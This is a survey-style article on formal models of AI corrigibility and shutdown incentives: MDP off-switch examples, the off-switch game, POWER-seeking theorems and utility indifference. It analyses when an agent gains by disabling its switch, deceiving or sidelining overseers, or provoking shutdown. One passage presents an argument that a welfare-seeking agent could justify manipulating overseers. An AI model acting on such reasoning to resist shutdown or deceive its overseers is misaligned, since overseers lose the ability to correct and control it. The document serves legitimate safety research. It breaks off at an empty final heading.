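# Formal models with human overseers inside an AI agent's environment

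## How an agent's value depends on a person who can intervene

Many mathematical models in AI safety describe an artificial agent that pursues an objective while people can still stop it, override it or change its instructions. An overseer is a person or group with that ability. An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes what the agent does or can do, such as pressing an off switch, taking over the controls or rewriting the objective. Although the mathematics varies considerably, a common question in these models is whether the agent does better, by its own measure, when the overseer has less influence over what happens. The answer depends largely on what a model assumes about the overseer, especially whether she knows something the agent does not.

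The question goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published the following year, argued that advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves from harm unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, put the argument in terms of expected utility: an unplugged chess robot wins no games, so a robot that values only won games acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, then gave a name to the disposition that designers would want instead. By their informal definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum it

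- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report the breakage;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

### A machine that someone can stop

Most of the formal work builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard description of a single agent acting over time. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now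 counts as 0.81. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, and the optimal value is the highest value any policy can obtain.

Take a machine with two states, running and stopped. While it runs, it earns a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. After each step the overseer stops it with probability p. A stopped machine earns nothing and never restarts. Write V for the value of running. The machine gets 1 now and, with probability 1 − p, finds itself in the same position one step later, so

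V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

The value is 10 when p = 0 and about 5.26 when p = 0.1. A 10% chance of being stopped removes nearly half the value because the machine faces that chance after every step.

Suppose now that the machine can choose to spend k steps disabling the switch, during which it earns nothing and the overseer cannot stop it, and then run undisturbed for ever. That plan is worth 10 × 0.9^k. If disabling the switch takes six steps, the plan is worth 5.31, slightly more than the 5.26 from leaving the switch alone, so the optimal policy is to disable it. If it takes seven, the plan is worth 4.78, and the optimal policy is to leave the switch alone. The reward function contains no term for survival, so the machine's only incentive to disable the switch is the reward it would lose by being stopped.

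It also comes from the assumption that a stop is worth nothing. Let W be the value, by the agent's own reward function, of being in the stopped state. Then

V = (1 + 0.9pW)/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

| Value of the stopped state, W | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 10 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 10.95 | 11.64 |

Running undisturbed forever is worth 10 to the machine. The value of running falls as p rises only when W is below 10. If W is exactly 10, the machine neither gains nor loses by being stopped, and if W is above 10, it would gain from provoking a stop.

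The definition of an MDP doesn't require W to be zero. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) represents shutdown as a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state, and its reward functions assign a number to that state as to any other. A terminal state that gives a reward of r per step is worth 10r at a discount factor of 0.9, so some reward functions make shutdown the best outcome available. The paper's theorems therefore cover most reward functions rather than all of them. Omohundro's chess robot is the special case in which the robot receives reward only while it is running, so the stopped state is worth zero.

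### Three representations of the overseer

The machine example represents the overseer only as a number, p, in the transition probabilities, with no goals or knowledge. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test environment of this kind. An agent crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path runs through a cell where, with probability one half, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends, and it keeps losing points while it is held. Episodes last at most 100 steps. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. In a model like this, an agent reduces human influence by moving to states where an intervention is less likely or has less effect.

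The chance that a fixed overseer stops the agent can vary from state to state. But the agent in an ordinary MDP already observes the state and has its reward function, so it learns nothing useful from being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the main defect of the representation, because it makes a person switching off a robot no different from lightning striking it.

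"The Off-Switch Game" models the overseer as a second player. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility function but does not fully know it. It can act at once, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. Her decision depends on how good the action is for her, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot reduces her influence when it decides without her, most obviously by acting at once but also by switching itself off. It defers to her when it could have acted alone but leaves the decision to her.

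Causal models offer a third representation, in which the overseer's instruction is one variable among several in a diagram of causes and effects. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time that a user spends talking to it. A variable H records the user's request, with H = 0 for a request to shut down, and a variable S records whether the system has in fact shut down. One decision of the chatbot comes before the request and another comes after. The notation do(H = 0) means that the analyst sets H to 0 by fiat, whatever would normally have determined it, and follows the consequences through the diagram. (Causal modelling calls this operation an "intervention" too. The word here keeps its other meaning, an act of the overseer.)

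The diagram distinguishes two ways of reducing human influence that a single probability does not. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, which changes H. Or it can ignore the request, for instance by opening a new chat window and carrying on, which cuts the link from H to S. If the chatbot always prevents the request, it never has one to disobey, so only the hypothetical do(H = 0) shows how it would respond to one.

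An analyst can often convert one representation into another, but the conversion can change the result. In one case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work through, a coin with a fixed bias replaces the human in their off-switch game. The decision then no longer depends on the quality of the action, so waiting for it is never strictly better than the best choice the robot could make alone. Carey and Everitt model the human's request as an ordinary variable rather than a second player's decision, because they are interested in the agent's decision problem. This lets them allow any pattern of human behaviour, whereas the off-switch game assumes a human who is rational or close to it.

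The models also differ in whose value they measure. In the machine example, the value is the agent's reward, which may be unrelated to what the overseer wants. In the off-switch game, the robot's payoff is the human's utility, so a loss to her is a loss to the robot. Carey and Everitt include the human's utility explicitly in the diagram and use it to judge the agent's policy, whatever the agent is maximising.

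### The gain from blocking

For all three representations, the agent's stake in preventing an intervention reduces to a short calculation. It is elementary bookkeeping and not a theorem from the literature. Sort the possible circumstances into those in which the overseer would intervene if the agent let her, and the rest. In the rest, blocking changes nothing except that the agent has paid for it, so those circumstances cancel when one compares blocking with not blocking. What remains is

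**gain from blocking = q × (B − A) − c**

where q is the probability that the overseer would intervene, B is the agent's expected value if it blocks the intervention, A is its expected value if the intervention goes ahead, and c is the expected cost of blocking. Both B and A are averages over only those circumstances in which she would intervene.

To check this in Leike and colleagues' warehouse, suppose the direct route takes ten steps. An agent that gets through scores 40 and an interrupted one scores about −100, so the bracket is 140. With q = 1/2, the product is 70, so the agent gains by detouring to the button if the detour adds fewer than 70 steps, as it will on a grid no larger than ten cells by ten. In the machine example, a stop can come at any later step, so q has to be a discounted probability, 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p). For p = 0.1, q is about 0.474. Multiplying it by the bracket, 10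 − 0, gives 4.74, which is the difference between 10 and 5.26.

The averages cover only the circumstances in which the overseer intervenes, and this restriction can reverse whether the agent gains from blocking her. Suppose an action is worth 4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25, while stopping is worth 0. The action is worth 1.5 on average. If the overseer stops the agent at random a quarter of the time, the action is also worth 1.5 on average when she intervenes, so the bracket is 1.5 and the agent gains 0.375 from blocking her, less the cost of doing so. If she can see whether the action is good or bad and stops the agent only when it is bad, she still intervenes a quarter of the time, but the bracket is −6 and blocking her loses the agent 1.5 even if blocking is free. The results differ because the informed overseer's decision depends on the value of continuing, and this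 dependence drives the off-switch game.

Soares and colleagues do nearly the same calculation in their paper on corrigibility. Their agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A manipulative first action lowers the probability of a press by δ, but it also takes χ off the value of carrying on when nobody presses the button. They prove that the agent's net gain from manipulation is δ times the difference between the value of carrying on after manipulation and the value of shutting down, minus χ times the probability that nobody would have pressed the button anyway. For example, if carrying on is worth 10 without manipulation and 9 with it, and manipulation cuts the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent gains from manipulation whenever it values shutdown at less than 7.75. They also prove that an agent that values shutdown highly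 enough gains from getting the programmers to press the button. Such an agent might deliberately do harm to persuade them.

In this model, the button press carries no information about how good it would be to continue, so the model can use the same value for continuing in every case. This assumption is restrictive, and it puts the model among those whose overseer intervenes with a fixed probability, even though the story involves programmers making a decision.

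One can read each formal model as a claim about the sign of B − A. For Omohundro's robot, B − A is positive because an unplugged robot gets nothing. Designers who adjust the value of shutdown try to make it zero. A well-informed overseer who shares a payoff with the agent makes it negative. The same reading applies to corrections that leave the agent running. Omohundro argues that the chess robot will resist if someone changes its utility function so that it also plays checkers, because the change would mean less chess, which is what it values now. Here A is the value that the unaltered robot would assign to the altered robot's future.

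A large enough cost c makes blocking unattractive even when the bracket is positive. Designers could raise c with better locks, or with penalties for deception and for obstructing the switch, but Soares and colleagues think this approach is generally unsatisfactory. A penalty doesn't change the bracket, so if the bracket is positive, the agent still has a reason to look for a way of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. It has no such reason when the bracket is zero or negative. Their argument is strongest for agents capable enough to find routes their designers missed, and weaker for a system whose few options the designers can list.

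### What else the overseer supplies

The formula assumes that blocking changes nothing else, but often it would. The person who can stop a machine may also repair it, pay for its electricity or tell it which jobs are worth doing. An agent that blocks her may lose all of that help, even in cases where she would never have intervened. The calculation must then also subtract the expected value of the lost help.

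Losing the overseer's help can determine whether an agent gains by blocking her. The earlier machine, with p = 0.1 and no reward after a stop, might earn 1 per step only because the overseer maintains it, and 0.5 without maintenance. Blocking her then gives a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, against 5.26 for going on as before, so the machine does better to accept the risk of a stop, even if disabling the switch carries no penalty. It gains by blocking her only if it can earn more than about 0.53 per step without her maintenance. Agents with the same objective and the same off switch can therefore differ in whether they gain by disabling it, depending on how well they can maintain themselves. Dependence on people is a safeguard only as long as the agent has no other source of supply.

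Information can play the same role as maintenance. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call an observation material if the highest expected utility the agent can attain falls when it can no longer make that observation. An overseer's comments may be material even if she never touches the switch. If the agent can disable the switch only by cutting the channel she speaks through, it also loses the value of her comments. The informed overseer in the earlier example is different because her knowledge affects the outcome through the stop itself, and the bracket already includes that effect.

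A lower chance of intervention need not mean that the agent has undermined anyone. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. Judged only by p, the probability of intervention, this looks the same as deception. The two differ in their effect on human influence, which here means how far the overseer's choices change what happens, through both the chance of an intervention and its effect. An agent that gives the overseer less reason to press the button leaves her influence intact, while one that deceives her or disconnects the button reduces it. A model with a second player or a causal diagram can represent this difference, but a model with a fixed probability cannot.

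### Incentives, optimal policies and trained systems

The gain from blocking is positive when the agent would obtain more expected value by blocking than by letting the overseer act. A positive gain is an incentive, which is a property of the decision problem. An optimal policy may still not include blocking, because the agent may have no means of blocking or may have a third option that is better than both. Soares and colleagues note that programming a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button is straightforward. The gain from blocking may already be positive for such an agent, but in their account the difficulty begins when an agent has enough autonomy and intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating the programmers or building new agents that lack a button.

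Carey and Everitt draw a related distinction between definitions based on an agent's incentives or intentions and those based on what it does. Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, and state their formal conditions in terms of what a utility function incentivises. Carey and Everitt instead define their variant of corrigibility by the agent's behaviour and its consequences. They claim that a tester can therefore check it without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises a utility function.

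Most trained systems do not follow optimal policies. Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs, and they acknowledge that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to hold for learned policies too, because the field works to push those policies towards optimality, but they do not prove this. A learning algorithm may never try the action that disables the switch, or may try it too seldom to discover that it increases reward.

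Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a suite of small environments that includes the warehouse. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well. In the environments where that reward omits something the designers cared about, both scored poorly on a second measure of the intended behaviour, which was hidden from them. In the warehouse, the agent is meant to ignore the button, but it earns the most visible reward by using it. Leike and colleagues had expected the failures, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for pursuing a goal that its reward omits.

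## Overseers as a fixed part of the environment

An overseer who is modeled only through the transition probabilities of an MDP behaves the same way whatever the agent's reward function is. The best-known results about such models keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, so they assume an overseer who treats all goals alike. A real overseer would presumably step in more often if the agent had harmful goals.

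Turner and colleagues start from an MDP without a reward function and ask what optimal policies have in common across possible reward functions. In one example, they take the video game Pac-Man, keep the maze and the ghosts, discard the usual score and treat "game over" as a terminal state. The ghosts play the role of an overseer with an off switch. In the position they show, the player dies by going left and can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by not going left, even though most of these functions are very different from the game's score.

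### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s, γ) of a state s, for a reward function R and discount factor γ, measures how well an agent starting there could do at the goal R. Their measure, which they write in capitals, averages this over a distribution D of reward functions, with two adjustments:

**POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

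Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, because the discounted weights of all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit.

Suppose D gives each state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state gives the same reward at every later step, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back, the extra option adds less, and POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

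Moves that an agent can undo hardly affect POWER. When two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is close to zero for a patient agent. Large differences come from irreversible moves, such as shutdown.

POWER also depends on D. If D puts all the reward on the shutdown state, that state has the highest POWER in the environment. A general claim about shutdown therefore needs a way to compare distributions.

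### What "most reward functions" means

A reward function on a finite set of states is a list of numbers, one per state. Shuffling the numbers among the states gives another reward function, and the set of all such shuffles is called an orbit. In Turner and colleagues' sense, a comparison between two options holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second, so a tie counts as "most". As they acknowledge, this is a count and not a probability, because it gives every shuffle the same weight although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

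For example, suppose an agent chooses between shutdown, a library and a garden, and stays in whichever it chooses. The rewards are 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Two of the six possible orders put the 5 on shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same count.

The proofs extend this counting to larger environments. A visit distribution lists how often, after discounting, the agent visits each state under a given policy. Suppose that going left and going right lead to separate regions, and that the agent can't reach either region any other way. Suppose also that swapping certain pairs of states turns every visit distribution available on the left into one available on the right. The right-hand region then contains a copy of the left-hand one. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping the rewards of those same pairs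 produces a reward function that makes going right strictly better. Each function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so at least as many functions favour right as favour left.

This theorem holds at every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it needs. A second theorem, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, needs a match only between the places where the agent can end up. Its corollary is the result about shutdown. Such an agent tends not to end up in any particular state where it could remain for ever, provided there are other such states. It might still pass through one of these states, but it cannot leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

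The matching must be exact, so the theorems can describe only some kinds of overseer. If an overseer stops the agent with probability 0.1 on one path and 0.03 on another, renaming the states will not generally turn one set of visit distributions into the other. Turner and colleagues list such irregular randomness among the obstacles to applying their results. The theorems fit best where the agent can choose to enter or avoid shutdown.

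Optimal policies do not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which seeking it is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with very high values can raise it, but those few count no more than any others toward a majority.

### One shutdown state and k alternatives

Suppose an agent chooses once among k + 1 end states, one of which is shutdown, and stays in the one it picks. If the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/(k + 1), and avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 with one alternative, 0.9 with nine and 0.99 with ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution makes no difference, because only the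 ranking of the rewards matters.

The result assumes that the reward for shutdown is drawn from the same distribution as the others. If the designers instead fix it at r, while the k other rewards remain uniform between 0 and 1, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown whenever at least one of those rewards exceeds r, which happens with probability 1 − r^k.

| Reward for shutdown | Avoiding shutdown is optimal, k = 9 | k = 99 |
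|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the others | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 0.61 | above 0.999 |
| Fixed at 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 |

Fixing the reward at a high value helps a great deal when the agent has few alternatives. When it has many, there is a good chance that one of them is better, even if the fixed reward is near the top of the range.

### Options that an overseer opens

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare the options open to one agent and do not model anyone else's. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents. To conclude that an agent that keeps its options open will resist its overseers, we must also assume that human intervention closes more of the agent's options than it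 opens. This assumption is built into a model that represents intervention as a terminal state, but it may not hold for other kinds of intervention.

In one example, a robot is in a workshop with an overseer at the door. If it bars the door, it can finish in either of two places inside. If it lets her in, she takes it off its current job and moves it to the main hall, where it can finish in any of six other places. The robot stays wherever it finishes, and the rewards for all eight places are drawn independently from the same distribution. The best place is in the workshop with probability 2/8, so barring the door is optimal for only a quarter of reward functions. With b places available after blocking and a places available after the intervention, blocking is optimal with probability b/(a + b), which is more than one half only if b > a. This is consistent with the 2021 theorems, which imply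 that letting her in is optimal for most reward functions in this environment.

Averaged over goals, the robot can gain by letting the overseer in even if she is slightly more likely than not to switch it off. Suppose she switches it off with probability p and otherwise moves it to the hall. With uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 in the shutdown state, 2/3 in the barred workshop and 6/7 in the hall. Letting her in gives an expected POWER of p/2 + 6(1 − p)/7, which is above 2/3 as long as p is below 8/15, or about 0.53.

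The example works because the robot cannot reach the hall without her. If it could open the hall itself, it could reach all eight places after barring the door, and her help would add none. The missing premise is therefore more plausible for an agent that can already do most things alone than for one that depends on people.

### Clark's veto claim

Counting reward functions does not show what any particular agent gains or loses from oversight. In *The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August, Clark (2026) derives a claim that involves no distribution over goals. In his model, overseers hold a veto, a standing power to change, suspend or end the agent's goal or the agent itself. He distinguishes their capacity to use it (the switch exists and works) from their propensity to use it.

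Let X* be the agent's expected attainment of its goal if nobody ever uses the veto. Let v be the probability of an override, and L the expected loss when one happens. Expected attainment is then X* − vL. If X* is 10 and L is 5, the agent expects 9 when v = 0.2 and 8 when v = 0.4. Clark claims that this decline holds for any goal that takes time to achieve and needs the agent's objective to stay the same meanwhile, unless the goal by its very content requires people to exist and fare well. He attaches several conditions:

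- The agent gives overrides no credit for correcting it. Clark calls such an agent settled. It expects to learn nothing from an override, and it does not expect overseers to catch mistakes that it would otherwise make. An agent can be certain of its goal and still fail this condition if it doubts its own competence, in which case an override may be a gain.
- The resources that people supply stay fixed, as does their capacity to intervene. Clark compares two worlds with the same electricity, hardware and repairs, and not a world with people and a world without them.
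- The distribution of losses per override stays fixed. Suppose v rises from 0.2 to 0.4 because many milder overseers join in, and L falls from 5 to 2. Expected attainment then rises from 9 to 9.2.

Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" under these conditions, meaning that it is almost true by definition. If every override causes the same average loss and nothing else changes, more overrides must cause a larger total loss. The machine that loses all further reward when stopped is a simple case of this. The claim's relevance to real systems therefore depends on whether any of them are settled. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common settled systems are and that nobody has tested the part about competence. The claim also gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it does not settle whether lowering v would be worth what the agent gives up.

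Clark's more distinctive point is that even an agent whose goal really is human welfare could have reason to act against its overseers. Such an agent cannot serve its goal by getting rid of humanity, but Clark distinguishes the people who hold the veto, such as operators, laboratories and regulators, from the people whose welfare counts, which may be everyone. The overseers may intervene because of legal liability, competition or political pressure, and some of those interventions would lower the welfare that the agent is pursuing. Deceiving or sidelining a few overseers could then raise total welfare, even after subtracting the harm to them. If a thousand people hold the veto over a system that serves eight billion, and everyone has equal welfare, wiping out the overseers' welfare entirely lowers the total by one part in eight million.

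This depends on how the goal treats autonomy. Clark concedes that the gap closes if the goal forbids manipulating even one overseer, rather than only penalizing it. It also closes if people lose welfare simply by being subject to unaccountable power, because the loss then falls on the whole population. His numerical condition for when manipulation is worthwhile is less well supported. It compares the most the goal could attain with the population's total welfare, and he assumes without evidence that the two are equal.

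### Random desires and real agents

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an advanced agent's desires might be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what instrumental rationality would then imply. He proves that in a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. In other cases he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires in many decisions, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

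The bias towards later choices resembles the k/(k + 1) result. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If it plans ahead, it takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to every later one. With k later prizes and independent, identically distributed desires for them, the agent waits with probability k/(k + 1). But an option that leads to more choices can be less safe. Gallow also imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Under some assumptions about how it plans, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. This distinction between safety and having more choices doesn't arise in the shutdown theorems, because a terminal state ends both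 the agent's operation and its choices.

Gallow applies the same caution to people. Removing them might leave the agent with fewer choices, since other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions. An agent's power, meaning its ability to pursue its own ends, also need not come at humanity's expense. Clark replies that his claim does not depend on random desires, so doubts about how to sample them do not affect it. He argues that settled agents have reason to keep running because their goals take time. This is a fair reply about the direction of the effect, but Clark grants that one cannot predict behaviour from it without also knowing the effect's size.

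Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from the theorems to catastrophe. He argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs agents that are likely to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people could not stop an agent that was already seeking to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to seek that. In one of his examples, an agent that wants to save the whales would also want to be in a good position to do so.

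Thorstad's next objection uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything outside, and by the theorems most reward functions favour going in. With nine end states outside and ninety-one in Dreamland, for example, random independent rewards make staying out optimal only 9% of the time. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. Or the defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to that answer, but it gives up the original argument's assumption that rewards can be shuffled freely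 among states.

Dreamland is unconvincing as a safety measure, but it shows that k depends partly on how the modeller divides up outcomes. This dependence also weakens the workshop example, where the six places in the hall count as six options only if the robot's goals distinguish between them.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled reward functions tell us much about a real agent, which acts on the values it has. He values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more shuffles in which a crime comes out best, yet it barely changes the chance that he would have grown up to prefer one. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, puts this in terms of designers. It argues that what matters is how agents will behave given the goals that people actually choose and the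 judgement they apply. Turner and colleagues had already granted that designers usually try to specify good reward functions. They added that it may be hard to find ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking, but the theorems do not establish how hard.

Two later papers bring the mathematics closer to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. It shows that similar tendencies arise in many retargetable decision procedures, roughly those that a change of parameters can redirect towards different outcomes. This addresses the objection that real systems are not optimal, but the result still describes tendencies across many possible targets.

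Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address more of Thorstad's worry. They define the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it must choose between shutting down and carrying on. The result therefore covers only the goals that training leaves open, instead of all possible goals. It does not show which of those goals a real training process would make more likely, and Thorstad argues that capable systems with broad training would generalise better than simple ones do.

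*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a more limited version of the original idea. Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about the decisions an agent faces and about its goals, in particular that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. His agents move through finite decision trees and may have any utility function over the final outcomes, which he draws at random without favouring any outcome. In this setting he proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most goals. He also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. Without substantive information about an agent's goals, one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power.

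The workshop example shows how this can happen. When the overseer shuts the robot down with probability 0.7, barring the door has the higher average value under uniform rewards. If instead each place, including the shutdown state, is worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, access to six places rather than two matters much more, and letting her in has the higher average value for any shutdown probability below about 0.80. Someone who did not know which kind of goals the robot had could not tell which choice gave it more power.

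Tarsney expects his results to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In his framework only final outcomes matter, so an option that lets the agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good as every alternative, whatever its goals. An overseer can't make any further outcomes available to an agent in that position. Tarsney leaves open how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, because it is unclear to him whether it will be hard to train power-seeking tendencies out of an agent.

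## Compensating an agent for being shut down

Designers who can't predict an agent's goals can still try to change the value it receives when someone shuts it down. In the opening example, running undisturbed is worth 10 to the agent, so giving shutdown a value of exactly 10 removes its reason to disable the switch without giving it a reason to provoke a shutdown.

The idea predates the word "corrigible". Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A misbehaving AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonators or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it has no reason to try.

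### One utility function for each case

Soares and colleagues study the proposal in their shutdown-button model. The agent takes an action a1, makes an observation o that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and takes a second action a2. The programmers have written two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt at stating their goals and may be wrong. U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a single function U that gives the agent

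- an incentive to shut down after a press;
- no incentive to prevent a press;
- no incentive to cause a press;
- an incentive to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- an incentive to maximise U_N otherwise.

The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to add them, counting U_N only if nobody presses the button and U_S only if somebody does. This requires programmers to decide how good shutdown is compared with normal operation. They can describe exactly how they want the agent to shut down without deciding this, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it expresses. If shutdown's utility is set too low in the combined function, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if it is set too high, the agent gains by causing one.

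Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, would accept a high value for shutdown and even make shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that can reach its own off-button will push it, and one that works out how to escape human control will turn itself off rather than harm anyone. An agent that can't reach the button is harder to handle, because it has to get people to press it. Soares and colleagues regard such an agent as very dangerous, while Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is less serious than it looks.

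### The compensating term

A fixed value for shutdown can be right for only one set of prospects. If the machine finds work that pays 1.5 per step, running is worth 15, and a shutdown value of 10 leaves it 5 better off for avoiding a certain stop. If its pay falls to 0.8, running is worth 8 and the machine would rather be stopped. Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on Armstrong's technique, in which the compensation depends on the agent's first action:

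**U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) without a press, and U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) after a press**

**f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]**

The first part of f gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown itself. If a clean shutdown is worth 3 under U_S, then f is 7 when running is worth 10 and 12 when running is worth 15. In both cases the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. An agent that acts many times needs a separate correction for every possible partial history.

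Since f does not depend on a2, it cannot affect the second choice, so after a press the agent acts on U_S and shuts down. When the agent chooses a1, its expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a1], whatever the probability of a press. In the expression for the gain from blocking, B therefore equals A, and only the cost c remains. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept any loss of U_N, however small, to change the probability of a press. It chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button.

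### What indifference leaves out

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire comes loose, the agent leaves it loose, because repairing it would take time that the agent could spend pursuing U_N.

An indifferent agent won't spend resources to deceive the programmers about the button, but it has no reason to keep them informed either. Suppose the agent notices that U_N omits a harm that the programmers care about. They would want to know this before deciding whether to stop the agent. Telling them would take a moment and bring no benefit under U_N, so the agent says nothing.

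Soares and colleagues think the hardest failure to fix involves an agent's successors. In their example, an agent starts a construction project and writes the software that will control the heavy machinery. The agent can make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button, or save a little effort by leaving that out. The figures below are illustrative.

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
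|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The compensation grows to cover any damage the machinery would do after the button is pressed, so the agent chooses the second version to gain 0.01. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, traces the same flaw in Armstrong's original formula to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which means that anything that makes shutdown go worse also raises the agent's compensation.

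Despite the theorem, the formula can still give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose the agent will watch a coin toss worth 10 under U_N if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises from 5 to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

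Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. It could do damage if the agent had no access to its own button, because the agent might commit itself to destructive acts whenever things went badly, to make sure the programmers pressed it. The theorem about manipulation doesn't rule this out, because it compares actions by their value given that the button isn't pressed, and the arm raises that value.

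### Causal indifference

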